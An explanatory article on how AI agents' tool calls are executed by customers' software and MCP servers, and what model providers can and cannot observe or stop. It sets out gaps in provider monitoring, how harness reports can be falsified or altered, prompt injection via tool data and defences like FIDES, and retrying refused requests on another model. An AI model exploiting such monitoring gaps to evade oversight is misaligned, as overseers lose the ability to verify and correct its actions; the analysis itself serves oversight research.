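# Client-side tool execution and what AI model providers cannot see of agent actions

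## Who does what when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs repeatedly toward a goal. A tool is any operation the model can request, such as a database query, a shell command or a payment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. The company that runs the model usually does not run the tools. Its servers send out a request for an action, someone else's machines carry it out, and the servers may later receive text about how it went.

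For example, an online shop might build an agent to answer its support messages. The provider is the company that runs the model and receives requests to it, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The customer is the person or firm that holds the account with the provider and builds or operates the agent, here the shop. (Someone who buys from the shop is called "the shopper" below.) The harness is the program that runs the agent. It calls the model, passes on the model's requests for tools and returns the results. In this example, the shop's developers wrote the harness, and it runs on the shop's servers. The tools are functions in the shop's own code that look up an order, refund it or send an email. To make a refund, the shop's code contacts the payments company Stripe, which submits the refund to the shopper's bank. Of the other three firms involved in the refund, the provider deals only with the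 shop.

This division of labour matters because much of AI oversight after release depends on the provider. Anthropic argues that model developers should invest in monitoring after release because earlier tests cannot show how people use agents in practice. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), the launch post for an agent that works in its own remote browser, OpenAI promised a "monitor model" that can pause a suspicious task, along with automated and human review. Such a promise is harder to keep when the customer's software carries out the actions. Each customer also decides separately what its agents may do. One shop lets its agent refund up to $50 without human review, another sets no limit, and a trading firm connects the same model to a brokerage account. Each decision may be sensible on its own. But each customer sees only its own agent, and the provider receives traffic from all customers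 but sees only requests and reports, so quite possibly nobody sees the risk that builds up across their agents combined.

### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model produces tokens, the short units that make up text, even when it "calls" a tool. The developer's software includes a description of the available tools in the prompt. The model then generates either an ordinary reply or structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Other software reads the output, determines which it is, and decides whether to run anything. *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

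An agent repeats this exchange in a loop, a pattern that Costa and colleagues trace to two research systems, ReAct and Toolformer. At the shop it might go like this:

1. A shopper writes that a kettle never arrived. The harness sends the provider this message, the shop's standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model outputs a request to run the order-lookup tool on order 1182.
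3. The harness reads the request, queries the shop's database and finds that the courier lost the parcel.
4. The harness sends the provider a new request, containing the earlier messages, the model's tool request and the result of the lookup.
5. The model outputs a request to run the refund tool. The harness runs it and reports back, and the cycle goes on until the model produces an ordinary reply to the shopper or something else stops it, such as a length limit.

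The harness starts each of these exchanges, and the provider's servers only respond. The provider therefore receives the result of a tool that the shop runs only if the harness makes another request. If the shop's program issues the refund and then ends, the provider has the request for a refund but no information about the outcome. The harness also controls what goes into each request. Anthropic instructs developers to send the whole conversation every time, but a developer can write a harness that shortens it or leaves parts out.

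Client-side execution means that a tool runs in software or on machines the customer controls, and server-side execution means that it runs on the provider's infrastructure. Anthropic runs web search and code execution itself, for example, and several rounds of searching can take place inside its systems before the customer receives a response. But it states that the vast majority of tool-use traffic involves tools that customers define, which run client-side. Tools that the provider specifies can also run client-side. Anthropic publishes the specifications for tools that run shell commands, edit files and control a desktop, and it trains its models to use them, but the customer's software carries out the commands.

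OpenAI added this exchange to its models on 13 June 2023 under the name "function calling" (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). On 25 November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools, intended to spare developers from writing a separate connector for every source (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). OpenAI began offering hosted agents, for which the provider runs the harness as well as the model, with Operator in January 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic offered the same arrangement for agents that customers design (*Claude Managed Agents*), and OpenAI did so in September 2026 (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026).

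### Proposal, execution, reported result and effect

Someone who says that the shop's agent "issued a refund" could mean any of four things.

| Term | Meaning | At the shop | Who observes it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed call | The model's structured request to run a named tool with given arguments | A request to refund $40 on order 1182 | The provider and the shop |
| Execution | Software running the tool | The shop's server sends a refund instruction to Stripe | The shop, and Stripe at the receiving end |
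| Reported result | What the party that handled the call sends back to the model as its outcome | The words "refund issued" | The shop and the provider |
| Effect | What actually changed outside the conversation because of the call | $40 reaches the shopper's account | The shopper and the shopper's bank |

Usually all four match, which is why people treat them as the same thing. They differ more often than one might expect, mostly for innocent reasons.

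A proposed call may never run, because, as Costa and colleagues note, the application decides whether to execute it. In 2023, OpenAI advised developers to add a confirmation step before an agent sends an email or makes a purchase. If a manager at the shop turns down the refund, the provider still has a proposed call identical to one that went through, and it learns of the refusal only if the harness reports it. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that appears to act alone in its data may have a human reviewer at a later step whom the company cannot observe.

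The call that runs may also differ from the one the model proposed. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide for developers, advises against making the model fill in arguments that the program already has. In its example, the model calls a refund function with no arguments, and the shop's code supplies the order number. The proposed call that the provider sees then does not identify the order, although the number may appear elsewhere in the conversation. The guide also recommends merging functions that always run one after another, so one proposed call can trigger several operations. Both practices are sound engineering, but they leave less information in the provider's records.

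The reported result is whatever the harness sends. OpenAI lets the developer choose the format, which can be structured data, an error code or plain text, and the model interprets whatever arrives. If the shop's email tool returns only the word "sent", the model gets no proof that the email went out. The model also does not receive the code behind a customer's tool, so a test version of the shop's refund function that only returns "refund issued" could produce the same transcript as the live one. Anthropic ran into this problem when it analysed 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Some ordered financial trades, and the company could not determine whether the trades took place. It also believed that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were evaluations.

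Sometimes the harness deliberately withholds a tool's output from the model. In a design described by Costa and colleagues, the harness keeps the output in its own memory and gives the model only a placeholder name. When the model later uses that name as an argument, the harness substitutes the real value before running the call. This is a security measure: instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email cannot steer a model that never reads it. But the model's provider then receives neither the real output nor the real arguments of the later call.

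Even a complete and honest report can turn out to be wrong. According to Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses*, the status "Refunded" means that Stripe has initiated the refund, and does not guarantee that the money has reached the shopper. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* says that the shopper sees the credit roughly 5 to 10 business days later, and that the refund can still fail, for example because the bank account has closed. The bank then returns the money, which can take up to 30 days, and Stripe notifies the shop, which has to find another way to pay the shopper. By then the support conversation is long over, and the shop has no particular reason to tell the model. With some bank debits, the shopper might instead receive two credits, if their bank opens a dispute while the shop is issuing the refund. The transcript of a $40 refund could therefore be the same whether the shopper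 received nothing, $40 or $80.

The formal model in Costa and colleagues makes the split between result and effect exact. It represents the world that tools can read and change as a datastore, one member of a set $\mathcal{D}$ of possible datastores, and treats each tool $f$ as a function:

$$[\![f]\!]: \mathcal{D} \times str^* \to \mathcal{D} \times str$$

A tool takes the current datastore and a list of text arguments, and returns a piece of text (the result) and a changed datastore (the effect). In the basic version of the loop, the harness adds the text to the conversation and passes the changed datastore to the next tool call. The model's only inputs are messages and tool definitions, so the datastore never reaches the model or a provider that sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In this formalism the text and the change arrive in a single step, whereas in a real shop a bank can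 undo a refund weeks after the tool reports it.

### Questions to ask of any deployment

The same model can sit inside very different arrangements, so anyone who wants to establish what a provider could know about a given agent needs answers to five questions:

1. Who runs the harness?
2. Who runs each tool?
3. What does the harness send back to the model?
4. What does each party store?
5. Can anyone join the requests into one session, meaning all the model requests that belong to one run of one agent?

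Answering one of these questions rarely answers another, and product names are a poor guide. OpenAI's Agents SDK is a software library that runs the agent loop inside the customer's application. Its Agents API is a hosted service in which OpenAI runs the harness, but the customer can still supply the sandbox (an isolated computing environment where the agent's commands run) and handle function calls in its own application. The shop could move its support agent to the Agents API and still run the refund function on its own server.

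Where an agent's tools run does not determine whether the provider stores data. According to OpenAI's *Agents API* documentation, the service retains session state even when the customer hosts its own sandbox. No choice of sandbox makes the service support zero data retention, under which a provider does not store a customer's requests and responses after serving them.

The question about sessions is probably the hardest for a provider to answer from its own records. Anthropic can follow a whole run of Claude Code, its own coding agent. For its public API, it reports having no reliable way to link independent requests into sessions, so it studied tool calls one at a time, each with the conversation that came with it. The shop's account shows which requests came from the shop but not which belong to the same run. If the shop gives complaints to one agent and payments to another, each with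 its own conversation, the provider receives a discussion of a lost kettle and a separate request to pay out $40, and may have no reliable way to connect them.

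## What the provider sees in a single function call

Suppose a shopper tells the shop's agent that order 4417 never arrived, and the model proposes to refund the full 80 euros. The refund takes two requests to the provider, with some work on the shop's own servers in between. The provider receives the proposed call and then the outcome that the shop's software reports, so the common summary that it sees calls but not outcomes is slightly wrong. The report may be complete, shortened, wrong or invented, and the message format is the same in all four cases.

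The examples below use the current formats of Anthropic's Messages API and OpenAI's Responses API. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the provider. OpenAI still supports an older format, Chat Completions, but requires the Responses API for tool calling with GPT-6 Astra.

### The tool definition

Before the model can propose a refund, the shop has to describe the refund tool. In Anthropic's format, the description could look like this:

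```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order to the original payment method.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount_eur": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_eur"]
  }
}
```

The tool definition is written in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values. It contains the tool's name, a sentence about its purpose and a schema that lists the tool's arguments and their types. OpenAI's version has the same content, with the schema under `parameters`, and adds an optional `strict` setting that makes the model's arguments follow the schema reliably.

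After the first request, the provider holds this definition, the shop's standing instructions and the shopper's message. It has not received the code of the refund function, the key that lets the shop's server move money through Stripe, or the shop's table of orders. The definition is weak evidence of what the code does, because the shop's developers wrote both and nothing in the exchange compares them. Strict mode can guarantee that the amount is a number, but not that the function refunds that number of euros.

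The tool may not perform any operation. Anthropic recommends tool calls for getting output in a fixed format, and suggests one wherever a developer would otherwise write code to extract a decision from the model's prose. So the shop could define `issue_refund` only to record the model's recommendation for a clerk to read later.

The request can also include a `tool_choice` setting that forces the model to call a particular function. If the shop uses it to force the refund call, the model chooses only the arguments, so the proposed refund is little evidence of what the model would have done otherwise. The provider receives this setting with the request, so it can at least distinguish a forced call from one the model chose.

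### The reasoning, the proposed call and the stop signal

The provider's servers then run the model and return a response. Here is a shortened version in Anthropic's format:

```json
{
  "stop_reason": "tool_use",
  "content": [
    {"type": "thinking",
     "thinking": "The courier lost the parcel, so a refund is due.",
     "signature": "Xk29..."},
    {"type": "tool_use",
     "id": "toolu_A1",
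     "name": "issue_refund",
     "input": {"order_id": "4417", "amount_eur": 80}}
  ]
}
```

The first block contains the model's reasoning, the only part of the exchange where the provider has more information than the customer. The readable text is only a summary, which the customer can switch off. The `signature` field contains what Anthropic describes as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the shop sends back unchanged in later requests. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides summaries on request.

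The full reasoning could be quite valuable to an investigator if the provider still has it, which depends on its storage rules. It might suggest whether the model proposed the refund because the courier had lost the parcel or because the shopper had persuaded the model to offer one. But the model generates this reasoning before the shop's server acts, so it contains no evidence about whether the refund went through.

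The second block is the proposed call. OpenAI's equivalent is an item in the response's output list, with the arguments packed into a string:

```json
{"type": "function_call",
 "call_id": "call_A1",
 "name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": "{\"order_id\":\"4417\",\"amount_eur\":80}"}
```

One response can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume it will. Each call has its own identifier, which the shop's software later uses to match a result to that call.

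According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a `stop_reason` of `tool_use` means that the model is calling a tool and the customer should now run it. In a log, this value is easy to misread as a record that the tool ran. OpenAI's sample code for the Responses API searches the output for items of type `function_call` and does not check for a signal like `tool_use`.

The exact proposed call is the best evidence the provider will have about this refund, because the provider's own servers generated it. Anything the provider learns after this point comes from the shop.

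### Execution on the shop's server

The provider plays no part in running the tool. The shop's server might look up the payment for order 4417, compare the 80 euros with the order total, and send Stripe an instruction with the shop's Stripe key. The provider does not receive the database rows the server read, the key or Stripe's reply, unless the shop later copies them into a message.

The provider also does not learn when the refund happened. It can measure the time between delivering the call and receiving the next request, but a forty-minute gap might be due to a slow payment system or a wait for a manager to return from lunch.

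The shop can also check a call before executing it. For example, a person or a program might approve each refund. Costa and colleagues built a harness called FIDES, which labels data by how far the agent can trust it and runs a consequential call only if the labels satisfy a security policy. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. Blocked calls stay in the provider's records, so counting harmful calls there would overstate the harm, by an amount that depends on how many customers run such checks.

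### The reported result and the next request

Suppose the shop's function finishes and returns the words "refund issued". The harness wraps them in a result block. Here it is in Anthropic's format and then in OpenAI's:

```json
{"type": "tool_result",
 "tool_use_id": "toolu_A1",
 "content": "refund issued"}
```

```json
{"type": "function_call_output",
 "call_id": "call_A1",
 "output": "refund issued"}
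```

The identifier connects the report to the call, but not to anything at Stripe or in the shop's database. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the `content` field as optional, so the shop can send a report that contains nothing about the refund. The shop's software also sets the optional `is_error` field, which marks a failure. If the field is missing, the shop has not reported an error, but one may still have occurred.

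The provider checks the form of the results it receives. Anthropic's API rejects a message that puts text before the result block. It also rejects a follow-up that omits the result of a client-side call, at least when the response mixed client-side and server-side calls. These checks keep conversations in order but don't test whether a reported result is true. If anything, requiring a result for every call gives developers a reason to send filler when they have nothing to report.

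The providers' own sample code shows that a made-up result travels through the same fields as a real one. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* hard-codes the weather in San Francisco as "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", and a comment marks where the developer should put a real lookup. OpenAI's sample horoscope function returns the same prediction for every star sign, that the user will befriend a baby otter next Tuesday.

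The provider receives the result in the next request. A harness that uses OpenAI can send the new result with a `previous_response_id`, which refers to a response OpenAI has stored, instead of resending the conversation. This gives OpenAI a more reliable record, because the earlier part of the conversation comes from its own storage rather than the customer's copy.

OpenAI recently added a partial check on customers who send their own copy. From GPT-6.2 onwards, if a customer rewrites an earlier tool result, the API drops any of the model's reasoning that came after it and gives the reason as `prefix_mismatch`. OpenAI describes dropping the reasoning as a safeguard against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, but the check also reveals some altered results. If the shop reports "refund issued" and later changes this to "refund refused", the API flags the mismatch,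 provided the request includes reasoning that followed the original result. The check does not detect a report that was false from the start, and deleting a whole item does not by itself trigger it.

Once the model has the tool's result, it will probably generate a message telling the shopper that the refund is on its way. This adds a second statement of success to the transcript, but it doesn't independently confirm the refund, because the model's only evidence is the tool's result.

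If the loop ends after the call, the provider receives no result, and it is hard to tell why. Perhaps the refund succeeded and the shop sent the shopper a standard email without using the model. Perhaps the program crashed before it reached Stripe, or a manager rejected the refund. Or perhaps the shop wanted the call only as a recommendation.

### Five outcomes behind one transcript

Even if the loop continues and the provider has the whole transcript, with the complaint, the call to refund 80 euros on order 4417, the words "refund issued" and a polite reply to the shopper, at least five different things could have happened.

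| What happened | What the shop did | What the shopper received |
|---|---|---|
| Refund paid | Sent Stripe an instruction for €80, which went through | €80 |
| Test system | Changed a row in a test database | Nothing, because the shopper was a developer |
| Amount changed | Applied a €50 limit in its own code | €50 |
| Call blocked | A manager rejected the refund, and the harness reported success anyway | Nothing |
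| Payment failed later | Queued the refund, which the bank returned days afterwards | Nothing, until the shop pays another way |

A developer could have mundane reasons for reporting a blocked call as successful, even though it sounds like deliberate deception. Anthropic says Claude retries an invalid call two or three times before it apologises to the user. A developer who expects similar retries after a rejection might return "refund issued", let the agent finish, and have a colleague write to the shopper.

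If the function returned the amount, the payment status and a label for test systems, the provider could tell the €50 refund from the €80 one and recognise the test, but it would still be relying on the shop to report accurately. If a refund failed days afterwards, the provider wouldn't know unless a later request contained some sign of the failure, such as a message from the shopper asking where the money is.

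How much should the provider learn from reading such a transcript? Suppose it knows from some outside source, such as a survey of customers, that 70% of its refund transcripts come from live systems and 30% from tests. (These figures are invented for illustration.) It then reads the transcript for order 4417. Let $p$ be the probability that a system produces exactly this record, and suppose that $p$ is the same for live and test systems. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the transcript comes from a live system is

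$$P(\text{live} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{0.7\,p}{0.7\,p + 0.3\,p} = 0.7$$

The $p$ cancels, so the estimate stays at 70%. Reading the transcript more closely doesn't help, and neither does reading more transcripts of the same kind. The provider should expect about 700 of every 1,000 such transcripts to be live, but it can't tell which ones. The probability that a shopper got 80 euros is not 70% either, because four of the five outcomes in the table can occur on a live system. If nine in ten live refunds end in full payment, that probability is $0.7 \times 0.9$, or 63%, for this transcript.

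Real transcripts do often contain clues, and the same formula shows what a clue is worth. Say that 90% of live systems return a detailed payment reference and only 60% of test systems do. A transcript with such a reference raises the estimate from 70% to about 78%:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.78$$

A clue helps distinguish live systems from test systems to the extent that it appears more often in one than in the other. Good test systems imitate live ones, which weakens the clues, and a customer who wants to mislead the provider can copy the clues it looks for. The provider may therefore be able to draw reasonable conclusions about its customers in general but still be quite unsure about a particular case, such as order 4417.

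### The last moment at which the provider can stop a call

The provider can refuse the first request, and it can interrupt a response that its servers are still generating. At Anthropic, safety classifiers (programs that look for signs of misuse) can end a response with the stop reason `refusal`, and the response names the category of policy that triggered it. At OpenAI, a content filter can interrupt a response, which then ends with the status "incomplete". Anthropic tells developers that they can usually get an answer to a refused request by retrying it on another Claude model, and it documents how to set this up.

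How much an interruption achieves depends partly on whether the shop uses streaming, in which the provider sends a response piece by piece as the model generates it. Without streaming, the provider can finish its checks before it delivers anything. With streaming, OpenAI first sends the name of the function, then fragments of the arguments, and finally an event to mark that the arguments are complete. If the provider stops the response halfway, the shop's software might be left with this:

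```json
{"order_id": "4417", "amount_eur": 8
```

A well-designed harness discards the fragment. A harness that repairs broken JSON by adding the missing bracket would refund 8 euros instead of 80. When a response contains several calls, the first may already be running on the shop's server while the model is still generating the second. Anthropic sends the stop reason near the end of the stream, so a harness that runs each call as soon as it is complete may act before it receives the stop reason showing that the response ended in a refusal.

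Once the shop has received a complete call, the provider cannot stop it from running. In the ordinary pattern of request and response, the provider has no open connection for sending a cancellation, and even if it had one, the shop's software could ignore the message. The shop might run the call within milliseconds, or leave it in an approval queue for a week and run it after the provider has closed the shop's account.

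The provider can still decline to answer later requests. The request it declines includes the reported result, but declining it doesn't undo the refund. Declining can even make things worse. If the agent was going to refund the shopper and then cancel a replacement parcel, a refusal between the two steps leaves the shopper with both the refund and the parcel.

This remaining power is more useful when the agent spreads its actions over many requests. If the shop's agent works through 200 refunds one at a time, the provider can stop it after the third. But if the model puts all 200 calls into one response, the provider can stop them only before it delivers that response. Both companies offer a setting that limits the model to one call per response, but the customer decides whether to use it.

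### Provider-defined tools that the customer runs

Anthropic's `bash`, which lets a model request shell commands, is probably the most consequential of the tools that a provider defines but the customer runs. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, including commands that start other programs. According to Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the output comes back as an ordinary tool result, so everything above about reported results also applies to `bash`.

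The provider knows what `bash` is supposed to do because it wrote the definition, whereas a customer's function named `issue_refund` could do anything. A command that deletes a folder with a standard program is also more informative than a call to a customer's private function, because anyone can look up what the program does.

The advantage shrinks when the command refers to things on the customer's machine. Suppose the shop's agent proposes this:

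```bash
./refund.sh 4417 80
```

The provider receives these few words, but not the script `refund.sh`, unless the agent wrote or printed it earlier in the conversation. The application keeps one shell process running between commands, so files, the current folder and environment variables (named settings that programs read) carry over from one command to the next. A variable that points the script at Stripe's live or test system may have been set before the agent's first request. A single command can also do the work of many calls, for example by running the script on every order listed in a file. The provider would see one proposed call whether the file listed three orders or three thousand.

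In Anthropic's format, the block type usually shows who was supposed to run a tool. Calls to `bash` appear as `tool_use`, like calls to the customer's own functions, while calls to tools that Anthropic runs appear as `server_tool_use`. With OpenAI, the tool's name may not show this, because its shell tool can run commands either in containers that OpenAI hosts or on the customer's machines. An investigator who finds a shell command in the records therefore also has to find out how the customer configured the tool.

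## How the Model Context Protocol changes who sees a tool call

The shop's developers wrote the refund function themselves, but few firms want to write a connection to every product they use. When the support agent needs to open a ticket in the shop's helpdesk system, the developers can use a ready-made tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP standardises the connection, but how much of it the provider sees depends mainly on whose software connects to the tool.

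### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code or the shop's own harness. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and sometimes data or prompt templates. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that handles the connection. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the protocol does not dictate how applications use language models, so a host usually calls the model in the ordinary way. The host copies the server's tools into the tool definitions it sends to the provider. When the model proposes a call, the host passes it to the client for that tool's server.

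An MCP server can be local or remote. The client starts a local server as a separate process on the same machine, and the two exchange text through the server's standard input and output. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account. A remote server communicates over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and typically serves many clients. "Local" describes only where the server runs, so a local server on a shop's laptop can still create tickets in a helpdesk company's cloud.

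The current revision of the specification is dated 28 July 2026 and follows the Model Context Protocol revision of 25 November 2025. Two of its messages matter most here. With `tools/list`, the client asks the server which tools it offers, and the server returns their names, descriptions and input schemas. With `tools/call`, the client asks the server to run one of them. A request to open a ticket about a lost parcel might look like this, with the HTTP headers and some of the metadata left out:

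```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":12,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"create_ticket",
  "arguments":{"order_id":"4417","subject":"Parcel lost"},
  "_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
    {"name":"shop-support","version":"1.0"}}}}
```

The standard metadata describe the protocol version, the client software and the client's capabilities, but they don't identify the model, its provider or the conversation that led to the call. If the helpdesk company finds this request in its logs, it can probably trace it to the shop, but it may not know which provider's model proposed it.

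The July revision also removed a session identifier that used to travel in the connection. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), advises servers that need to remember something between calls to create a handle and have the model pass it back as an argument. This happens to help investigators because the handle passes through the model, so the provider receives it in one tool result and in the arguments of later calls. The old identifier did not need to reach the model. If the helpdesk server returns the handle `draft-77` for a half-written ticket, the provider and the helpdesk company can both have that string in their records, and someone with access to both could use it to match the calls.

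### One ticket, three arrangements

Suppose the model proposes a `create_ticket` call to ask the shop's staff to trace the parcel for order 4417. A separate company runs the helpdesk system that will store the ticket.

The shop might run the MCP server on the same machine as the harness. The server takes the arguments, contacts the helpdesk system with the shop's key and returns the answer to the harness. The provider sees an ordinary function call and may not be able to tell that MCP was involved. The shop's own management may not know either. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The vendor found some of these servers outside the companies' central inventories.

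Alternatively, the helpdesk company might run the MCP server, with the shop's client connecting to it over the internet. The helpdesk company then receives the MCP requests and can count calls across all its customers. The provider still sees no more than before, because the answer goes to the shop's harness first. The shop may have good reasons to shorten the answer there. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* warns that many servers return entire data objects, such as full Stripe invoice records, when the model needs only a few fields.

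Some of the exchange may not reach the provider. Under the July revision, a server can reply to a call with `input_required` if it needs input from the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. If order 4417 already has an open ticket, for example, the helpdesk server could request confirmation before creating another. A clerk at the shop clicks "yes", and the client sends the call again. The provider might see only one proposed call and one result, even though the helpdesk company handled two requests and the clerk approved the second ticket.

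In the remaining arrangement, the provider connects to the remote server itself. OpenAI offers this through the MCP tool in its Responses API, and Anthropic through what it calls the MCP connector. (Anthropic is also adding support for the July revision, as Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes.) The details below are OpenAI's. The shop includes the server's address in its request, along with a token that gives access to its helpdesk account:

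```json
{"type": "mcp",
 "server_label": "helpdesk",
 "server_url": "https://mcp.helpdesk.example/mcp",
 "authorization": "<access token>",
 "require_approval": "never"}
```

OpenAI's API sends `tools/list` to that address and stores the answer in the conversation. When the model proposes `create_ticket`, the API itself makes the call and adds an item that contains both sides of the exchange:

```json
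{"type": "mcp_call",
 "server_label": "helpdesk",
 "name": "create_ticket",
 "arguments": "{\"order_id\":\"4417\",\"subject\":\"Parcel lost\"}",
 "output": "{\"ticket\":\"T-208\",\"status\":\"open\"}",
 "error": null}
```

This lets the provider see several things it otherwise couldn't. The shop's harness can't shorten or rewrite the answer before OpenAI receives it, and OpenAI can measure how long the call took. If the connection fails or the server returns an error, OpenAI records that in the `error` field. The model can make several MCP calls during one API request, so OpenAI doesn't have to work out which requests belong together for those calls. OpenAI could also stop a call the model has proposed, because its own servers send it. After sending the call, OpenAI has no more control over the ticket than it has when the shop's harness makes the call.

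| Arrangement | Who sees the arguments | Who sees the server's raw result | Who sees the change in the ticket system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local server on the shop's machine | The provider as proposed, the shop as sent, and the helpdesk company as far as the local server passes them on | The shop; the provider gets the harness's version | The helpdesk company, and the shop if it looks |
| Helpdesk company's server, shop's client | The provider as proposed; the shop and the helpdesk company as sent | The shop and the helpdesk company; the provider gets the harness's version | The helpdesk company, and the shop if it looks |
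| Helpdesk company's server, provider's client | The provider and the helpdesk company directly; the shop through the provider's response | The provider and the helpdesk company directly; the shop through the provider's response | The helpdesk company, and the shop if it looks |

In the last row, the provider now sees one more column, but not the one that matters most to the shopper. The shop no longer sees the exchange first-hand. Its log of the call is now a copy of what OpenAI returned, unless it also checks with the helpdesk company.

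The last row also assumes that the helpdesk company runs the MCP server. OpenAI's tool accepts any MCP server on the public internet, including one that the shop runs itself. In that case the shop's software writes the answer, and "T-208, open" is no more independent than "refund issued" was. An investigator therefore needs to find out who runs the server. The server's address can help, but OpenAI's guide, which is older than its current documentation, says that OpenAI keeps only the schema, domain and subdomains after each request. If a hosting company puts all its customers' servers under one domain and separates them by path, the remaining address won't show whose server it was. OpenAI does not store the access token either.

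### Approvals and private servers

The current tools page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It also leaves the design of user interaction to each application. An MCP call in a log is therefore not evidence that anyone approved it.

OpenAI's MCP tool goes further by default. Before it sends data to a remote server, the API returns an approval request with the tool's name and arguments. The shop answers in a new request, and each approval covers one call. The shop can use the `require_approval` setting to require approval for every tool, skip it for listed tools, or switch it off entirely, as in the example above. The `allowed_tools` setting limits which of the server's tools the model receives. The shop could let the agent search tickets without approval, require approval to create one, and leave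 out the tool that deletes them.

Approvals give OpenAI information that it lacks for ordinary function calls. If a manager rejects the ticket, the rejection comes back through the API, and even if the shop never answers, OpenAI knows that its own servers did not make the call. An approval is harder to interpret because it arrives as a field in a request from the shop's software. A manager may have read the arguments carefully, or a line of code may approve everything. OpenAI advises customers to always require approval for sensitive actions but lets them skip approvals once they trust a server. Skipping them saves time, so the busiest and most established agents may well have the fewest approvals.

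Many firms keep their ticket system behind a firewall, where OpenAI's servers can't reach it. For them, OpenAI offers Secure MCP Tunnel, which connects a local or private MCP server to OpenAI's products without exposing the server to the public internet. The shop installs OpenAI's tunnel client and puts a `tunnel_id` in its request instead of a server address. OpenAI then sees the arguments and responses for a tool that the shop might otherwise have run through its own client, but it doesn't see the network around the server. The customer usually runs the private server, so the responses come from the same party whose account of events OpenAI would like to check.

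### What a direct connection leaves out

In the better case, the helpdesk company runs the MCP server and OpenAI receives "T-208, open" directly from it. The shop cannot change the answer, and the helpdesk company has little reason to invent tickets, so I think the answer is fairly good evidence that a ticket exists.

 It is less informative about everything around the ticket.

OpenAI does not receive the server's code and states that it has not verified remote MCP servers. The code behind `create_ticket` might write the ticket at once, queue the request and return a number before any ticket exists, or add a note to an older ticket. Some results also pass through a third party. OpenAI warns about "aggregators", firms that run an MCP server for someone else's product and forward requests to it, and recommends servers that the service itself hosts, such as Stripe's.

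OpenAI's connection also ends at the MCP server, so it does not include the server's onward calls. A new ticket might trigger an email to the shopper, an alert in the warehouse and a claim against the courier. A malicious server could also copy the shopper's address to an outside firm. OpenAI's record would be the same whether or not any of this happened. The Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate describes standard tracing fields that partly address this. With these fields, a trace can link the steps of a call from the host, through the MCP server, to the services that the server contacts. The server's operator still has to record its part of the trace and share it, and may have no reason to share it with a model provider.

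If a clerk closes T-208 as a duplicate an hour after the call, OpenAI learns of this only if the agent looks the ticket up again. OpenAI also cautions that servers may change a tool's behaviour unexpectedly. The tool's name and schema can stay the same when this happens, so two identical calls to `create_ticket`, one from March and one from May, may have run different code. The API does not fetch the tool list again while an earlier copy remains in the conversation, so the recorded description may be out of date.

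### What public downloads show about agents' tools

Since MCP servers are often public software, outsiders can study which tools exist without access to any provider's records. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which directly change something outside the model. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage over the period. (A figure caption in the AI Security Institute's summary gives the starting value as 24%.)

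The sample came mainly from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Stein began with 73,338 candidates and removed duplicates and GitHub projects with no stars. He then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard entries that were not MCP servers or did not clearly describe their tools, which left 19,388 servers. The model also sorted the tools into the three categories, and human validators agreed with it on 81% of the tools they checked.

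"Usage" here means downloads. Stein collected monthly counts from NPM and PyPI, the standard libraries from which developers install JavaScript and Python packages, and could match them to 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools. Downloads are counts for a whole server, so Stein treated each installation as one use of every tool on it. If server $s$ has $d_s$ downloads in a month and $n_s$ tools, of which $a_s$ are action tools, the rule amounts to

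$$\text{action share} = \frac{\sum_s d_s\, a_s}{\sum_s d_s\, n_s}$$

Suppose a helpdesk server has six tools that change tickets and four that only read them. A developer who installs it and only searches for old tickets still adds six uses to the action count and four to the perception count. One installation of a server with forty tools also counts as much as forty installations of a server with one.

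The result is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install servers that can act, but much weaker evidence about what agents do with them. Much of the rise came from tools for controlling browsers and computers, which a few popular servers provide. Only 36% of the tools in the sample were action tools when counted by number instead of by downloads. The starting figure is also uncertain, because Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for the older servers. A server that launched as read-only and gained write access later is therefore counted as an action server from the beginning, which would make the real increase larger than reported.

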